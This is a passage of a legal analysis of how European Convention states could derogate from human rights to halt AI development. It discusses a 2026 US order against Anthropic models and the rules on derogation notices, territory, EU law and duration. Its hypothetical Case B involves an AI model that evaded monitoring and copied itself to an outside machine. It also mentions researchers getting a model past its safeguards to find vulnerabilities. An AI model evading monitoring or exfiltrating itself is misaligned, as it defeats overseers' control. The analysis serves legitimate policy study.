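A government is in a better position if it has a legal basis, even a crude one. Suppose in Case A the cabinet uses an emergency powers act to issue an overnight decree ordering every data centre in the country to stop a long list of AI programs until further notice. The decree affects thousands of harmless customers, who cannot apply for an exemption. The limitation clauses might not permit an order that broad. Because the Court is more lenient at the start of an emergency, a derogation might excuse the decree for a week or two while officials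 wrote a better one. In Case B the government has six weeks to prepare, so it would have much less excuse for a crude order.

Some governments may prefer to avoid issuing orders. In June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Perez adds that the government's influence rested on voluntary agreements and that OpenAI complied under protest. In a Convention state, a company in this position would have no order to challenge. But if it could show that it could not realistically have refused, a court might treat the pressure as a restriction of its rights, and the government would have no law to justify it.

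### The American order of June 2026 in a Convention state

In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same Anthropic model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The order covered foreigners in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Perez notes that the government has not published the letter or stated its legal basis.

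According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested several less capable models, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in making the problem look small, but the government has disclosed no specific finding that contradicts its account. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, once a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

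Suppose that a Convention state had sent the same letter, for the same reasons, to a company on its territory.

The company would complain of interference with its property, and could point to its copyright in the software and the goodwill of its customers. The government might reply that it had barred only foreigners, and that the company had chosen to withdraw the models from everyone. This reply would probably fail, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

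The company's strongest argument would be that the order had no proper legal basis. If the government could not name a published law, the company would win on that point alone. If the government named its export law, the judges would ask whether a company could have foreseen that letting a foreign colleague in the next office use a model counted as an export. American export rules can treat such access as an export, but many countries' laws may not. In *Radelić v. Croatia* (2025), the Court found a violation because Croatian courts had confiscated a man's property under a law they applied only by analogy.

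Assuming the law was clear enough, national security would be a legitimate aim, and the Court hardly ever rejects the aim a government states. On fair balance, the government could argue that the order lasted less than three weeks, left the company's other models alone and ended once a filter was ready. The company would answer that it had received no written reasons and no chance to respond, and that weaker models on the market could do the same thing. The case would be close on duration alone, but the lack of written reasons would count heavily against the government.

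The company would still have to go to the national courts before it could complain to the Strasbourg court. Anthropic's position in June was close to what the national courts would require. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The foreign staff would have a good argument that they were discriminated against but a weaker one that they were harmed. Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in connection with another Convention right, and losing two software tools for less than three weeks might be too minor to affect private life. Their case would be stronger if they had lost their jobs, or if the state were one of the minority that have ratified Protocol 12, which contains a general ban on discrimination by public authorities. The Court requires very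 weighty reasons for treating people differently solely because of their nationality, and the government would have trouble finding any, because the bypass worked equally well for citizens.

In an EU state, staff from other EU countries could also rely on EU law, which protects them against discrimination at work and generally requires security measures to rest on a person's own conduct. They would probably get a ruling sooner that way than from the Strasbourg court. When the American order cut off European users, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports. A European government that copied the order would face the same complaint from its neighbours.

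Users would have the weakest claims. The right to freedom of expression includes receiving information, but no Strasbourg judgment appears to settle whether that covers answers from an AI model. Even if it does, users could have switched to the company's other models, and the availability of similar services helped defeat complaints by Ukrainians who had lost access to VKontakte and Yandex. Users abroad would first have to show that they were within the state's jurisdiction, which is mainly territorial. They might cite *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), in which two people living abroad could complain about British surveillance because the interference with their communications took place in Britain. The Court probably would not extend this to a lost subscription.

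A derogation would change almost none of this. The users, and probably the staff, would lose their cases even without one, so the Court would consider Article 15 only for the company's claim. The government would have to prove that a method of finding minor software flaws, which other models could also find, threatened the life of the nation, and it would fail to do so, as Armenia did.

If the bypass had let anyone use Fable 5 to shut down hospitals, and attacks had begun, the Court would probably accept that there was an emergency. The derogation could then excuse the government for acting before it had written down its reasons or heard the company. But it would not make up for a missing law or justify exempting citizens from the halt.

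### Whether to derogate anyway

A government could send a notice of derogation even if it expected its halt to pass under the limitation clauses. The best reason to do so is transparency, since a notice must contain an explanation. Without one, the public may learn little, as happened with the American order, when the people affected had to rely on the company's account. An explanation matters more for AI than for a riot or a flood, because outsiders cannot see what happens inside a laboratory.

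A notice also marks a measure as temporary, which helps guard against officials quietly extending a halt to smaller and smaller models. But unlike a flood, the danger in Case B might not pass on its own, because the company could resume the same training run on the day the halt expired. For a derogation over AI to have a real end, the government would have to name a condition, such as the company passing a particular set of containment tests.

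The third reason, from Greene, is that exceptional measures should not become part of the ordinary meaning of rights. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the June order with the 1990s, when the United States and other governments used export controls to restrict strong encryption. The controls failed because the software became freely available, and encryption now routinely protects internet connections and stored data. If judges had approved a ban on publishing encryption methods as an ordinary limit on expression, governments could cite that ruling today against AI researchers. Governments could likewise cite a ruling that upheld an AI publication ban to restrict later technologies.

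A derogation notice gives only partial protection against this, because the Court first considers whether the ban falls within the Convention's ordinary limits on rights. The government could help by conceding that the ban went beyond those limits and relying on Article 15 alone, but few government lawyers would give up their better argument to benefit future researchers.

The main argument against derogating is that it might make emergencies much easier to declare, even if the limits on expression stayed the same. If the Court accepted an emergency based on a testing institute's one-in-twenty estimate, governments could make similar claims about engineered viruses or any other danger that experts can quantify. Emergencies can also lead to detention without charge, which is worse for the people concerned than a broad reading of the property clause.

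Officials might also use any derogation the notice covered. If a government listed the rights to liberty and a fair trial as a precaution, that would make it easier for its police to hold researchers for questioning, even if the halt did not require it. The notice could itself cause harm. If a government announced that AI threatened the life of the nation, people might rush to withdraw money, and foreign laboratories might conclude that the system was worth copying.

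In Case A the government has a good argument for derogating, because it wants to hold suspects for longer than Article 5 allows. Its notice should cover only liberty and perhaps, for the searches, private life. In Case B the government could get most of the benefits of derogating without a notice. Parliament could write the reasons and an expiry date into the halt, and the government could write to the Secretary General to explain why it was not derogating, as France did during the riots of 2005. In Case C the measures restrict property, expression and private life, and these rights all have limitation clauses. A derogation would add little legally, and it would last until a foreign government changed its policy.

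## Who can derogate, how, and for how long

Only a state that is a party to the Convention can derogate, which excludes regional governments, AI regulators and the European Union. The International Law Association describes derogation as a right that a state may choose not to use. A state that wants to use it must notify the Council of Europe.

### Writing and sending the notice

A government usually writes to the Secretary General, attaches its emergency laws and decrees, and explains their purpose. The former Commission held in the Greek case that leaving out some of the texts breaks the notification rule. In an earlier case that Greece brought over British rule in Cyprus, the Commission said that a notice must let the other states understand the nature and extent of the derogation.

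The government need not name the articles from which it is derogating, though the Treaty Office, which registers notices for the Council of Europe, strongly recommends it. Wallace would make naming them compulsory. He draws on the legal scholar Michael O'Boyle, who asked why the Court should accept general derogations when states may not attach general reservations to the Convention.

The Treaty Office publishes every notice on its website and sends copies to all the member states. A government in Case B therefore could not use its notice to describe exactly how the company's model had copied itself to an outside machine, because other people might use the method. It could report what happened in general terms and keep the technical file for the judges. No judgment settles how much a government may leave out, but other states can understand the nature and extent of a halt without knowing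 the exact method.

Many notices use the cautious word "may", which leaves people unsure which of their rights still apply in full. According to the Council of Europe, the Treaty Office finds this wording potentially problematic. Estonia, for example, later explained that its COVID-19 notice did not mean that it would definitely derogate. In Case B the government could reduce the uncertainty by naming the measure it has doubts about, probably the ban on publishing, and stating that it regards the other measures as ordinary restrictions.

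If a state sends its notice after its measures take effect, it may do so only shortly afterwards. In *Lawless* the Court accepted a notice that Ireland sent 12 days after its detention powers came into force, and the derogation covered Lawless's detention, which had begun a week before the notice. The Treaty Office is stricter and counts a derogation from the day it registers the notice. The former Commission found that delays of three months over Cyprus and four months in the Greek case were too long. Neither delay invalidated the derogation, but the Commission warned that a failure to notify properly might invalidate one in another case.

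Governments have taken much longer to give notice without facing consequences. Wallace found that the United Kingdom took almost eight years to register a derogation for detention powers on the Isle of Man. He also counts almost six years for Malaya and Singapore, but most of that time had passed before the Convention came into force in 1953. Ukraine's first notice reached Strasbourg in June 2015, about ten months after the measures began. Wallace wants the Court to treat a late notice as a violation in its own right.

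A government would have little excuse for delaying its notice of derogation in an AI halt. In Case B it has six weeks to prepare the notice and could send it on the day the halt begins. In Case A it could send a short letter with the first decrees and add later ones as it issues them. After the 2016 coup attempt, Türkiye reported most of its decrees promptly in this way, but reported a few only after six months or more.

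### The territory named in the notice

Armenia's 2008 derogation named only the capital, Yerevan. In *Barseghyan v. Armenia* (2021), the government argued that the derogation also covered the applicant's arrest and detention in Gyumri, another city. The Court refused to extend it to a place that the notice did not mention, because Article 15 allows only what the situation strictly requires.

In Case A a derogation covering the whole country would be safer at first, because the attacker could rent new machines in a third data centre the next day. The government could narrow it later, as Türkiye did after its 1980 coup, gradually reducing the area until it withdrew the derogation in 1987. Ukraine instead limited its 2015 derogation to Crimea and the eastern regions, then extended it to the whole country in 2022.

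About two thirds of the copies in Case A run abroad, and security services might want to break into foreign machines to disable those copies. No state has derogated for operations outside its territory, and it is unclear whether Article 15 allows this. Wallace proposes amending the article so that a state could derogate wherever it has jurisdiction under the Convention.

### The second notice, to the United Nations

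A state that is also a party to the UN Covenant must, under Article 4 of that treaty, also officially proclaim the emergency and immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has derogated from and why. The Strasbourg Court has accepted less than a formal proclamation, but issuing one takes little effort and removes a possible objection to the derogation.

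Most states that derogate from the Convention also notify the UN. Moldova did not do so for its three short derogations in 2021 and 2022, and the UN's records show no notice from Albania or North Macedonia for their COVID-19 derogations. The Strasbourg Court does not appear to have rejected a derogation for lack of a UN notice. An AI company could still argue that measures taken without one conflict with the state's other international obligations.

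The two notices need not be identical. Latvia did not tell the UN about its derogation from the right to education in the Convention's first protocol, because the Covenant has no matching provision. The Covenant does not protect property either, so the main restriction in a halt, which is on property, would belong only in the Strasbourg notice. The ban on publishing and the detentions would belong in both.

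The UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, is also stricter about derogations. The International Law Association reports that the Committee has never found an emergency measure justified under Article 4. Companies cannot complain to it, but a detained engineer could if the state had accepted its power to hear individual complaints.

### How governments decide at home

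Of the 28 states that answered the Council of Europe's questions in 2022, only Finland, Latvia, Spain and Türkiye had an established procedure for deciding whether to derogate. The United Kingdom has a procedure for giving effect to a derogation in domestic law.

| State | Who decides | Parliament's part | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The government; a minister then "designates" the derogation by order | Both Houses must approve the order within 40 days; it lapses after five years unless they renew it | No state of emergency needed |
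| Finland | The government, on the foreign ministry's proposal | Reviews the decrees that bring emergency powers into use | Only the gravest military crises |
| Latvia | The foreign ministry, after the cabinet has adopted emergency measures | No vote on the derogation itself | Obeying the treaty might make it harder to prevent or overcome a threat to national security |
| Spain | The cabinet; the foreign minister alone if the matter is urgent | Must ratify the decision, or the government has to revoke it | The treaty's own rules |

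A British derogation order affects only domestic law, and the House of Lords quashed one in 2004. If Parliament rejected an order over AI, a detained engineer could rely on the full right to liberty in a British court, while the notice might still protect the United Kingdom in Strasbourg. An order can take effect before Parliament votes, so ministers could act at once in Case A.

Under Finnish law as it stood in 2022, the government could not have derogated in Case B, and could have done so in Case A only by treating the attack as a military crisis. These limits would matter mainly for holding suspects for seven days. Finland began a comprehensive reform of its emergency law in February 2022.

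Latvia's wording suits an AI emergency better because it covers preventing a threat as well as overcoming one. Latvian officials also review a derogation whenever the measures that required it change, and withdraw it when those measures end. But Latvian law cannot loosen the Convention's requirements, so a Latvian government in Case B would still have to convince the Strasbourg judges that the danger was imminent.

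The Council of Europe study treats the urgency of a crisis as a reason to have a procedure ready beforehand. This seems right for AI, where a government might have to decide within days which ministry can judge a test result, who may sign the notice and what parliament must see.

### If the European Union ordered the halt

An EU-wide halt would stop a company from moving its training run to the country next door. But nobody could derogate on the EU's behalf. According to the EU's rights agency, FRA, all 27 member states are parties to the Convention but the EU is not, although its treaties oblige it to join. FRA also reports that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, blocked accession in 1996 and again in 2014, when it listed 11 problems with the draft agreement.

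The EU Court of Justice will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026 on a revised agreement for the EU to join the Convention. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, urges the court to reject it. In 2014 the court refused to let the European Court of Human Rights review EU foreign and security policy acts that it could not review itself, and Butler points out that the EU treaties have not changed on this since. His objection has little to do with a halt based on single market rules. It might matter more in Case C if the EU used its foreign policy powers against the companies abroad.

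The EU could probably derogate if it joined the Convention. Under the 2013 draft accession agreement, "the life of the nation" would have referred to the member states, individually or collectively, in cases against the EU. The accession package would also let people bring joint proceedings against the EU and its member states, according to *EU Accession to the ECHR*.

For now, the EU has to respect its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has no derogation clause. Instead, Article 52 of the Charter has a general limitation clause for all the rights, under which any restriction must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a general interest and be proportionate. This would probably allow a temporary halt, which would mainly restrict property and the freedom to run a business. It would not allow longer detention, because the Charter must protect liberty at least as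 much as the Convention does. But member states control police and prisons, and the official explanations to the Charter confirm that these states keep their power to use Article 15 of the Convention.

A company could complain in Strasbourg only about the state that enforced the EU's order. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), Irish officials had impounded an aircraft that a Turkish airline was leasing from Yugoslavia's national carrier, because a European sanctions regulation required it. The Court presumed that Ireland had respected the Convention, since it had no choice and European law protected rights to an equivalent standard. The same presumption would probably apply to a national regulator that sealed a data centre under an EU regulation that left it no discretion. The Court of Justice could annul the regulation if it breached the Charter, even if a member state had sent Strasbourg a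 notice of derogation.

For the EU, finding a legal basis might be harder than respecting rights. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the member states' ministers act much faster, without the European Parliament's consent, and they used it during the energy crisis of 2022. But it concerns economic difficulties, especially shortages, so a ban on training AI models is not an obvious use of it.

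A member state that acted alone would also have to satisfy EU law, because its halt would restrict trade in services between EU countries. The treaties permit restrictions for public security. Article 347 TFEU also provides for national measures in war, in serious international tension that threatens war, or in serious internal disturbances that affect law and order. It requires states to consult each other about the effects on the single market. Case A might become a serious internal disturbance, but Case B could hardly count as one before anything had happened.

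The Court of Justice reads such exceptions narrowly. In 2020 it ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic could not rely on law and order to refuse asylum seekers under an EU scheme, because they had not proved that they needed to depart from the rules. It was more flexible the same year in *La Quadrature du Net*, a French case about surveillance. It held that a government may make telecoms companies keep everybody's traffic data for a limited time if a serious threat to national security is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A foreseeable threat is easier to prove than an imminent one. This might help the government in Case C to log traffic to foreign AI services, though it would need a fresh justification for each renewal and an independent body able to review the order.

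The national security exemption in Article 2 of the AI Act frees some government uses of AI from the act's rules, but it gives ministers no authority over companies and no power to halt anything. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, criticise it for leaving much of governments' AI surveillance largely unregulated.

### How long a derogation can last

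Article 15 sets no time limit on derogations. The United Kingdom derogated over Northern Ireland for about 40 of the 44 years between 1957 and 2001. The UN Human Rights Committee expects derogating measures to be exceptional and temporary, but the Court did not adopt that rule in *A. and Others*. It said only that the length of an emergency may affect whether the response is proportionate, and noted that the British Parliament had reviewed the powers every year.

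The danger in Case B might grow during a halt. Engineers will still know how to train a dangerous system, the chips will still be in the data centre, and better methods will let people do more with the same machines. If the computing power needed to train a given system halved every year, a company would need about 71% of the original amount after six months and an eighth of it after three years. A halt with a fixed computing threshold would gradually stop covering the systems it was meant to prevent, so ministers would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would restrict more and more companies.

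The Court's existing safeguard is poorly suited to an AI emergency. In *Baş*, the Court said it would review derogations more strictly as an emergency became less intense, but the danger from AI might grow while the derogation lasts. A government could then argue every year that it needed more latitude than the year before. But it would also have had another year to pass ordinary laws, which would make a derogation harder to justify as strictly required.

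A domestic state of emergency can last longer than a derogation. Ireland kept its state of emergency in force for almost 56 years, until 1995, but derogated from the Convention for only about six of them.

Ending a derogation does not always restore the old level of protection. After the British government released its foreign detainees in 2005, it replaced detention, without derogating, with control orders that could confine suspects to a home for much of the day. The British courts ruled that an 18-hour curfew deprived a person of liberty, but that a 16-hour curfew would do so only if the other conditions were unusually harsh. The legal scholars Helen Fenwick and Gavin Phillipson, whom Wallace cites, called this a "covert derogation".

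Wallace proposes a new protocol to the Convention with two main requirements. Emergency measures would have to contain sunset clauses, which end them on a set date, and each state would have to create an independent body to review both the threat and the measures. A parliamentary committee or an official like Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation could carry out the review. The Strasbourg judges would mainly check that the review was genuine, which they could do without second-guessing a government's intelligence.

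He compares this with *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), about the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn. Russia refused to give the Court its classified decision to close the investigation into the massacre. The judges found that the Russian courts had never properly examined the claim that the decision had to stay secret, and held that Russia had failed to cooperate. They did not rule on whether the secrecy was justified. In an AI case, the Court could similarly ask whether anyone independent had examined the government's test results.

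Other forms of supervision already exist. The ECHR Blog lists an article by Kushtrim Istrefi and Stefan Salomon on the emergence of "non-judicial supervision" of entrenched derogations. The Parliamentary Assembly and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights can comment on a derogation while it is still in force, years before any judgment.

Sunset clauses are useful, but governments can easily get around them by extending the emergency. Many constitutions have them, yet the International Law Association found that governments often prolonged emergencies. France, for example, repeatedly extended its state of emergency between 2015 and 2017. A sunset clause therefore works better if an extension requires new evidence or a larger majority than the original vote.

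If a state has halted AI activity under a derogation, replacing the derogation with an ordinary licensing law is probably better than extending it again. Critics rightly object when emergency detention powers become permanent law, but European states have long required permits for nuclear plants and drug companies without suspending anyone's rights.

### A notice for Case B

The government in Case B could probably manage without derogating. If it sent a notice anyway, perhaps because it doubted that the ban on publishing was an ordinary restriction, an adequate one would contain the following:

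1. The facts of the emergency. These are the date on which training is due to start, the two occasions when the present model evaded monitoring, the one when it copied itself to an outside machine, and the testing institute's estimate of one in twenty, with the method behind it. The government should also disclose that one of the three groups of experts thinks the estimate far too high.
2. How a loss of control could stop hospitals, payments or electricity from working, and how likely that is.
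3. Why the state must act before training starts. The government would have to explain why it could not let the company finish the model and test it in isolation.
4. The measures, with the legal texts and a translation into English or French. They are a six-month halt above a stated amount of computing power, inspectors on site, and a ban on publishing the models and the methods behind them.
5. The rights affected, which are expression and, as a precaution, property and private life. The government should state that it is not derogating from the rights to liberty and a fair trial.
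6. The territory, which should be the whole country, because the company could move the run to another data centre.
7. The safeguards, including a court ruling on any challenge within a few weeks, private access for the judges to sensitive test results, an exception for people who warn the public, and monthly reports to parliament.
8. The end date and the conditions for lifting the halt earlier. The government could release a company once outside testers had confirmed that its present model could no longer evade monitoring or leave a sealed environment, and that the company could shut down every copy. Any extension would need a vote in parliament and a new notice with new evidence.

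The government might add that it has a duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, starting from the right to life in the Convention and the UN Covenant. This would support the government's aim, but it would not show that regulating AI requires a derogation.

The conditions for lifting the halt would be the hardest part to write. If they were too vague, officials could always find another reason to continue, and if they were too strict, no company could meet them and the halt would become a permanent ban. The government should therefore agree the tests with outside experts before the halt begins, and let a court decide disputes about whether a company has passed.
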